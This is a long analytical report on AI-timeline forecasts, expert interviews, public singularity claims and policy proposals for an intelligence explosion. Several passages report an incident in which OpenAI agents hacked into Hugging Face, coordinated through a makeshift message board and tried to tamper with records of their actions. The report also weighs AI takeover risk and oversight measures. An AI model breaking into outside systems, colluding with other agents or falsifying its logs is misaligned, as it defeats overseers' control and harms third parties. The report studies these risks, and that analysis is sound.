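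In late 2025 the panel forecast how well AI would score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But the test contained only 15 problems, as a reader noted beneath the institute's article, so 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five, a difference of only three problems.

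The forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In Wave 8 the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The experts also expected the horizon not to reach eight hours until 2030. Their two forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months during 2026 and then about every three years. Some may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they may also have been reluctant to extend a fast trend for long. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028. They had underestimated AI more than experts had in the past, and may have learned from those errors.

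Forecasters also made errors before LEAP. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both expected too little progress on three AI benchmarks, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that superforecasters underestimated AI the most.

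### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Their median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). OpenAI's models produced the Navier–Stokes proof about a year later.

Other forecasters did no better. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected a result of this kind in about 2054, and Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, only 17 people gave forecasts. Their median date was December 2035, though their question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

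LEAP members who gave low probabilities often argued that these problems need deep new concepts, which current AI could not produce. They also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Members who gave high probabilities stressed that proofs are easy to verify. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year and a half. A different company found the Navier–Stokes proof close to that date.

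The formal scores may look quite different, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports a solution. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so a proof from September 2026 cannot qualify by the end of 2027. The experts' 10% forecast for that date was therefore too high, even though they greatly underestimated mathematical progress.

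Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had read the rules closely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gave probabilities of 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For 2030, the scores would be:

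| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Median expert (20%) | Mayland (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Clay Institute recognises a solution | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| It does not | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The award for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved before, came more than seven years after the solution was published. A similar delay would give the experts the better score for 2030. Anyone using LEAP's record to judge forecasters should therefore look at what each question measures as well as the scores.

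### The 2025 forecasting survey

The 2025 survey by the website AI Digest, whose volunteers expected HLMI unusually early, had better results. It recruited its 421 participants mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
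| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with one clear underestimate and one modest overestimate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%, so later participants had an easier task. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. The survey gave an outdated starting value, but that explains little of the error, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

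Participants also overestimated some changes. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, came 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project. His score suffered most on RE-Bench, where he expected too much progress. His result was good, but not far above those of other well-informed forecasters.

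AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster AI progress overall than has occurred, but its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

### Whether past errors justify shorter timelines

LEAP's median expert expected AI to take more than five years to reach a FrontierMath score that it reached in little more than one. If the AGI forecasts are off by a similar factor, dividing the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 by four or five would put AGI around 2031.

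That correction is much too strong. FrontierMath tests the kind of easily checked work at which AI has improved fastest. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including those in which good work is hard to recognise and experience builds up over months. AGI's arrival date depends on the occupations AI takes longest to master, and a mathematics test provides little information about them.

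The 2025 survey is direct evidence that skill at forecasting benchmarks is little guide to when AGI will arrive. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and a crucial part of their disagreement is how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. Someone with long timelines can expect AI to pass every current test quickly and still think that most of the work needed for AGI involves abilities the tests don't measure. Even RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike research on a system with millions of lines of code.

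The many errors about AI capabilities are also correlated. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend were therefore wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. Todd also admits misreading how scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can be a sign of large later ones.

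The record justifies earlier dates for people whose long timelines depended on slow progress in capabilities. An expert who gave 2050 partly because AI would need until 2030 to do difficult mathematics can no longer rely on that reason. Experts who chose that date because they thought companies would struggle to turn test scores into reliable work have less reason to change it, though the revenue figures count somewhat against their view. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Sarma and colleagues add that no AGI forecast has yet resolved, so nobody can measure how far off such forecasts usually are.

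The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be tested much sooner than LEAP's 2050 forecast, but only imperfectly, because the milestone depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never have to make. The forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, though its authors are urging companies and governments to slow it.

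## What researchers say in interviews and in public

The numbers from surveys and forecasting panels seldom show why one researcher expects an intelligence explosion and another does not. Interviewers can ask for reasons, but they reach far fewer people. Prominent researchers and executives also give their views in podcasts, lectures and posts, often without defining the event they mean.

### Twenty-five interviews

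For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

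Seven participants had published on AI-assisted research or on the case for or against an explosion. Eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which is a good way to collect different arguments. But most participants already worked on the subject or knew someone who did, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

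Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make AI more capable in every area and so amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, participants worried that regulators and other institutions would fall behind. Six feared it would concentrate power, and one former company researcher thought the first organisation to automate its research might gain permanent control over the future of AI.

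It would be a mistake to conclude that 20 of the 25 expected an explosion. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least

$$20+16-25 = 11$$

people both named the risk and expressed such doubts. There is no contradiction in this, because someone can give an event a 10% chance and still consider it one of the most serious dangers. The interviewers also used a broad definition of automation, which covered any AI able to contribute meaningfully to the development of leading models. Claude already met that definition in 2026. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

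Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what might block it. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and many expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

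One doctoral student explained that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are enormously important, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart in advance. A model trained on past research tends to learn what a typical idea looks like, but the exceptional ones matter most. Two other participants thought that AI could already generate plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was rejecting the bad ones. There is evidence that AI sometimes predicts which ideas will succeed better than experts do. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because choosing between ordinary proposals is easier than recognising a new approach that will change the field.

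One company researcher was willing to put progress "on a calendar", assuming that METR's time horizon would double every four months and that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. That would take 20 months, until spring 2027, and it implies a horizon of roughly 3 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, so the forecast was too slow, even though some academics would have found it aggressive.

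Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve AI that could do research for internal or government use. Their more detailed count shows less agreement. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The main argument for secrecy was that a public release would help competitors. Another was that a company might get more from its chips by using them for its own research. The argument for release was that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. If the ten are right, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether an intelligence explosion has started, because they will not be able to test the systems driving it.

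Participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Several preferred requirements to report on progress, because a precise threshold may miss the real danger and a vague one is hard to enforce.

Two smaller studies focused on bottlenecks. David Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI in 2024 about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might be able to do them. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five researchers where the extra labour would speed up progress if AI fully automated AI research. With five participants, one changed answer shifts a percentage by 20 points, so these studies are useful for the bottlenecks that participants identified.

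The counts in the larger study are also somewhat uncertain, because a single researcher grouped the answers into themes and Claude classified participants' overall positions from the transcripts. Nobody measured how often a second reader would have classified them differently.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected self-improvement to start working gradually rather than at a sudden moment.

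Some participants with experience inside the companies thought they had better evidence. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people there remember the objections of two and four years ago and have seen them turn out false. Current employees said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. Academics said that decades of broken promises about AI had made their culture sceptical, and that peer review rewards criticism. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

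Participants pointed out that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. This could produce part of the divide even if company researchers had learned nothing from their work. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers expect an explosion, and 30 of those 50 join companies but only 10 of the other 50 do. Then 75% of company researchers expect an explosion, compared with 33% of those who stay in academia, although nobody has changed their mind. Interviewing the same people before and after they joined a company would help separate this effect from that of inside knowledge.

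Former company researchers have seen the work from inside and no longer depend on the company for a salary. There were only four of them, and their views on the path to automation were mixed.

All these interviews took place about a year before METR examined Anthropic's internal data. The academics' doubts about whether AI could contribute much to AI research have since become harder to defend, but their doubts about computing power and original ideas are still reasonable.

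### Claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026. The remark came days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Altman recalled that ten years earlier the idea had seemed very improbable, and that he and his colleagues had joked about it over lunch, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. He was more careful in a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code without people, as Shivam points out. The podcast remark is therefore most sensibly read as a claim that a gradual process has started.

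Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" three days before. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he cited recent cases of AI hacking outside systems and solving open mathematical problems. Musk had said much the same in January, and the psychologist Gary Marcus traces such remarks by him back to 2017, so the post is poor evidence that anything special happened in 2026.

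Demis Hassabis used a weaker phrase in May, saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the singularity had not arrived and that Altman did not believe it had either. In June Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI will do only part of the research in 2028, a self-sustaining loop cannot already have been running in July 2026. This convincingly answers the literal claim, though Altman could still say that the process was in its early stages. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, made a simpler distinction: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Progress can also be rapid because companies are buying many more chips.

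Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives defined the term. He tries several definitions and argues that AI meets none of them. Good's definition, for example, requires machines far more capable than any human. Marcus had listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best people should manage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and thought that AI could do at most two. He counted before the Navier–Stokes proof, but one more task would not change the conclusion.

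Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He points to companies that cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired people. This is evidence that AI is unreliable at ordinary office work, but an intelligence explosion depends on how good it is at AI research. He also argues that progress has not escaped human control, because people can still switch AI systems off. But they can only switch off systems they know are running, and OpenAI took days to discover that the agent inside Hugging Face was its own. Marcus doubts that superintelligence will arrive this decade but does not rule it out later.

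Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, whose essay appears in DT Next's *AI hype*, object that today's language models do not improve themselves. Developers fix a model's internal settings when training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. To get a smarter model, people have to start another training run and supply it with data and chips.

This is correct about a single model, but Good's argument was about a machine that designs its successor. A feedback loop could run from one model to the next even if no model changed while in use. Riemer and Peter's point is better evidence about speed, because each turn of the loop must include a training run. Like Ord's analysis, this makes Bostrom's scenario of an explosion within weeks or hours much harder to believe, but it doesn't rule out a slower one.

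Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved, but later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. The two statements are consistent, because machines could match people without setting off an intelligence explosion. They also suit a chipmaker, which benefits when customers think AI is extremely capable and has less to gain if governments think AI is about to run out of control. Huang could still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to look for better evidence than his word.

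Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, told Live Science that people should not trust the feeling of having reached a critical point. From anywhere on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. If ability doubles every year, the coming year will add as much as all the previous years together, and that was also true ten years ago. Seth's argument is a good answer to anyone who relies on a general impression of speed, but it does not apply to METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had itself doubled, because a steady exponential has a constant growth rate.

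Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman told TechCentral that the test that matters is whether AI builds better AI. Sidley thought this had begun and that Claude would design and write the next Claude, with people involved "only at the edges". Rosman would not confidently say so. His caution was justified, because in August no area of research that Anthropic measured had reached the level at which AI works without people.

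### Whether commercial interest explains the optimism

Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". He accepted that using AI to improve AI was "slowly arriving", but compared it to the long history of using tools to make better tools. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on incompetent security.

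In the 18 months that Todd examined, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months took between six and 18. The companies clearly benefit from the belief that their products are about to transform the world, but if that were the main reason for their forecasts, the forecasts should have been far too optimistic. If Altman's forecast for March 2028, made 21 months ahead, also takes one to three times as long as expected, the date falls between March 2028 and September 2031. This is a rough guide at best, because Todd's comparison covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and leaders may be less accurate about research than about products.

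Sceptics' evidence can go out of date quickly too. Live Science cited a top score of 30.2% on the latest ARC-AGI test as of 24 July. Astra more than doubled that score in September.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that people should not dismiss those who expect imminent superintelligence as charlatans, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the idea seriously. He separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that it will then quickly transform the world. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a person can accept that AI is heading towards all three outcomes and still think each will take decades.

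### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A November 2026 conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil is more useful than most public arguments because both gave a probability for roughly the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil puts it at around 20%, according to their host in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

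Commercial interest does not explain this difference. Erdil gives the lower figure even though he now works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from excitement about AI. Kokotajlo, who gives the higher one, runs a small research group that wants companies to slow down.

Erdil traced the disagreement to the software-driven explosion, which would require the feedback to continue a very long way before fading and might then give the world ten years of progress in six months. He does not think there is enough evidence to be confident that this will happen, and in the conversation he gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

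Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably get much faster. Today's AI still has serious weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, but he expects faster research to overcome them fairly quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that both men gave full automation of AI research an 80% chance before 2029. Erdil's 20% would then mean that he gives an explosion a 25% chance if automation happens, because

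$$0.80\times 25\% = 20\%$$

Kokotajlo's figure would require a chance above 62.5%. They would agree about what companies can automate but disagree about whether millions of artificial researchers could make good progress without more chips. The economic models differ on the same question.

The deadline is also tight. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. If AI research already moves at twice its normal pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it would have to speed up another tenfold. Chan and colleagues calculated that this would take about 17 months after full automation, so full automation would have to come by about July 2027 for research to reach that speed before 2029. AI could surpass human experts before progress became that fast, and millions of artificial researchers might shorten the wait. Still, a delay of a year or two could make Kokotajlo's date wrong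 even if he is right about the mechanism.

The gap between the two estimates is smaller than it sounds. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, so Erdil would move to even odds, or 50%, if he saw evidence that was four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Both men told Patel that the difference was not huge and that society needed a serious plan in either case.

Their forecasts for 2027 differ far more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. When he and Tamay Besiroglu spoke to Patel in 2025, they thought AGI was three decades away. AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone, but Erdil's timelines seem to have shortened a lot. He remains one of the better-known sceptics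 of a rapid explosion.

### Who changed their minds in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several well-known people to revise their forecasts within days. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi lists Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among others who gave new predictions.

Christiano's change attracted the most attention because of his experience. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots possible, and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), speaking for himself and not the foundation, he puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at roughly one in three if developers do not slow down. He also puts the risk of an AI takeover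 in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

Christiano's main new evidence came from mathematics. He thought October's surge of AI results surpassed the previous decade of AI progress in the field, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if machine learning research saw a similar surge. He acknowledged that it is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but pointed out that companies are investing far more in automating it.

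The surge is good evidence that AI can go from assisting experts to leading a field within months. It is weaker evidence that AI can do the same in machine learning, where results are often much more expensive to check. Christiano also cited the Hugging Face break-in, which is relevant to whether people can control AI rather than how fast it will improve.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures in Toronto in which Christiano said that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way. This figure has no deadline, so it does not conflict with the 10% for the coming year. Christiano admitted that such numbers are subjective opinion and that no quantitative model or set of comparable events supports them. Huang had made a similar point in September, when he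 called a 10% estimate of the danger by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, "not grounded on science". But without a good model, nobody can show that the probability is low either.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) writes that the future Christiano describes is remarkably close to what he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. His argument seems to be the same, so researchers who never accepted it have less reason to follow him than those who accepted it but thought there was plenty of time.

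Patel's change is more surprising, because he had argued for a year and a half that models learn too poorly from experience to do most jobs. He still thinks so, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he explains why he nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030. AI research has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text held out of its training, so AI could become very good at improving AI while remaining poor at other work. Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and the resulting models to be much better at almost everything.

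One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is finding measures that a system cannot satisfy by cheating. Patel replied that good methods have tended to spread beyond their original task. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text, both of which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects.

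That is a good answer to the claim that AI would need experts from every field to improve its data. It only partly answers Wu, because people chose the measures and noticed when a model was exploiting them. If an automated system chose a poor measure, it could make rapid progress on that measure but little on the abilities people care about.

Changes of mind like these are not independent evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo rely heavily on the same METR report, and Patel interviewed both Christiano and Kokotajlo. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), Hinton had been warning that AI might surpass people within ten years, but said that Christiano had put this as little as 18 months away in his lectures. Hinton called that forecast "terrifying". He was reacting to Christiano's forecast, so treating him as a separate source would count Christiano's evidence twice.

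Forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind AI 2027 before its publication and expected superhuman programmers to take longer, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. During 2025 the AI 2027 team moved towards this view, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. FutureSearch now finds many of the scenario's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. It is reasonable for forecasters to revise their dates as the evidence changes, but this means the latest dates will probably change again, which matters to anyone planning around them.

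thezvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people have overreacted. He gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a chance somewhat below 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. That is a little harsh, because METR had no product to sell and could check the companies' claims against unreleased models.

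He adds in thezvi, in *AI #194*, that people should not treat such forecasts as promises, or consider the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly. The right size of the correction is easy to estimate. Suppose that someone is equally inclined to trust Christiano, who gives superintelligence within a year a one in three chance, and a sceptic who gives it 2%. If companies continue at full speed and it does not arrive, the weight that person should give to Christiano's view falls from 50% to

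$$\frac{0.5\times 0.67}{0.5\times 0.67+0.5\times 0.98}\approx 41\%$$

If it does arrive, the weight rises to about 94%.

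## Whether the idea deserves policy attention

A government can prepare for an intelligence explosion without knowing whether Christiano or Erdil is right about the date. It has to judge whether an explosion is likely enough, and the available preparations useful enough, to justify the cost.

In 2016 two prominent reports gave reassuring answers. The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI found no sign that AI posed an imminent threat to humanity. The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* accepted the view of industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The forecast of decades is now hard to defend, since even Erdil, a sceptic, gives an explosion before 2029 a chance of around 20%. The White House report's other reason, that the right near-term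 policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, has held up better. The report also called for companies to keep the government informed about their progress.

### A small chance of a very large loss

The case for preparing rests on a modest probability, very large stakes and a shortage of time. Suppose a country needs three years to pass a law and set up an inspectorate. If progress became ten times faster 17 months after full automation, as Chan and colleagues calculated, the country would have to start 19 months before full automation, when nobody could be sure that an explosion would follow.

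Bostrom had asked for attention on similar grounds in 2003. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked how this should change the priorities of people with very different politics. They argued that almost everyone should put more weight on safety research and on preventing failures of coordination, such as a race in which developers skip precautions to finish first. But they also gave weight to speed, because people alive today would want to live long enough to benefit, so even those who take the danger seriously have a reason to avoid delay.

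A simple calculation shows how the argument works. Let $p$ be the chance of an explosion within ten years, $h$ the chance that it causes a disaster if governments have not prepared, $e$ the fraction of that danger a measure removes, and $L$ the loss from the disaster. On average the measure saves $p\,h\,e\,L$. If $p$ is 5%, $h$ and $e$ are 10% each, and $L$ is 10 trillion dollars, the saving is

$$0.05\times 0.10\times 0.10\times 10\text{ trillion} = 5\text{ billion dollars}$$

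An inspection scheme costing 1 billion dollars over the decade would be well worth buying, even though the chance of the disaster is only 0.5%.

But all these numbers are invented, and errors in them multiply. If $p$, $h$ and $e$ are each three times too high, the true saving is 27 times smaller, or about 185 million dollars, and the scheme costs more than it saves.

The measure may also do harm. Suppose that instead of sending inspectors, the government lets only a few licensed companies build advanced AI. If no explosion comes, society's dependence on so few systems might still raise the chance of an equally large disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected harm is then

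$$0.95\times 0.001\times 10\text{ trillion} = 9.5\text{ billion dollars,}$$

almost twice the saving, so the policy would be a mistake even if it cost nothing to run.

The argument still fails if someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss. Any chance that a measure prevents extinction, however small, would then justify any expense, but any chance that the same measure causes extinction would rule it out. This reasoning supports cheap measures that are unlikely to backfire much better than it supports drastic ones.

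### The September 2026 proposals

Chan and colleagues published the fullest current version of the argument on 28 September 2026. They include the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), all of them wrote in a personal capacity. It is significant that senior people at AI companies want governments to inspect their industry, although large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

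The first concern in the paper is that dangers would speed up more than defences. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The mismatch may be smaller in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital.

Chan and colleagues also expect automation to weaken human control. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the skill to fix them. A system with harmful goals could also build those goals into its successors. During the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

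An intelligence explosion could also upset the balance of power. Courts, legislatures and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. If a country seemed about to turn a small lead in AI into a decisive one, a frightened rival might attack first. Within a country, leaders who could run the state with AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

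Chan and colleagues group their recommendations under three priorities:

| Priority | Measures for governments to consider |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and how companies divide their research spending; reports of incidents involving internal systems; independent auditors inside companies |
| Steering and constraint | Safety requirements for continued development; a speed limit on the growth of capabilities; the ability to halt particular research jobs in data centres; isolated networks for some tests; tools for verifying international agreements |
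| Adaptation | Emergency plans; AI tools that help officials respond faster; safeguards that keep the government's own AI within the law; access to AI for citizens who want to detect abuses; medical defences against engineered diseases |

The spending reports would show governments how much each company spends on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Economists could then better estimate whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion, which is the main uncertainty in their models. Auditors could work like the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear power plants.

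Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare possible constraints and apply them as evidence emerges. They also suggest rewarding useful work, such as research on AI safety or treatments for neglected diseases, with prizes, tax incentives and computing power. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and state how they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

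The speed limit would be the hardest of these measures to write into law. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not tell whether progress had become 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A regulator enforcing a limit of twice the normal pace would need a much better measurement.

Chan and colleagues are quite uncertain about the consequences of an explosion as well as its likelihood. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. AI could also help with safety research, and rivals could copy advances quickly enough to preserve the balance of power. In the earlier calculation, $h$ could therefore be small even if $p$ is large.

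### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The best-known opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They reject calculations like the one above because AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

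Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that officials should choose policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

This is a strong objection to banning or licensing AI because of an invented 5%, but a weaker one to preparing at all, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement that the danger is small or can wait. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority. There is also more evidence now than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. METR's report makes it harder to argue that the feedback between AI and AI research is purely hypothetical,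 though it does not give a probability of an intelligence explosion.

### Attention to present harms

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by people who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse, argues that talk of extinction has diverted time and attention from the more obvious ways people could misuse AI. It also argues that extinction is the wrong test. A RAND study concluded that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war, because the world has too few usable warheads, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

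*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in reply to a proposal for a treaty banning superintelligence, warns that fear could drown out sober discussion and block useful tools. AI that could help someone design a deadly virus might also help researchers develop a universal vaccine.

The point about extinction is right, but it barely weakens Chan and colleagues' case, because the cyberattacks, pandemics and job losses on their list would justify preparation even if humanity were certain to survive. The vaccine example is a good argument against a ban but a weak one against reporting or audits, which would still let companies develop the vaccine.

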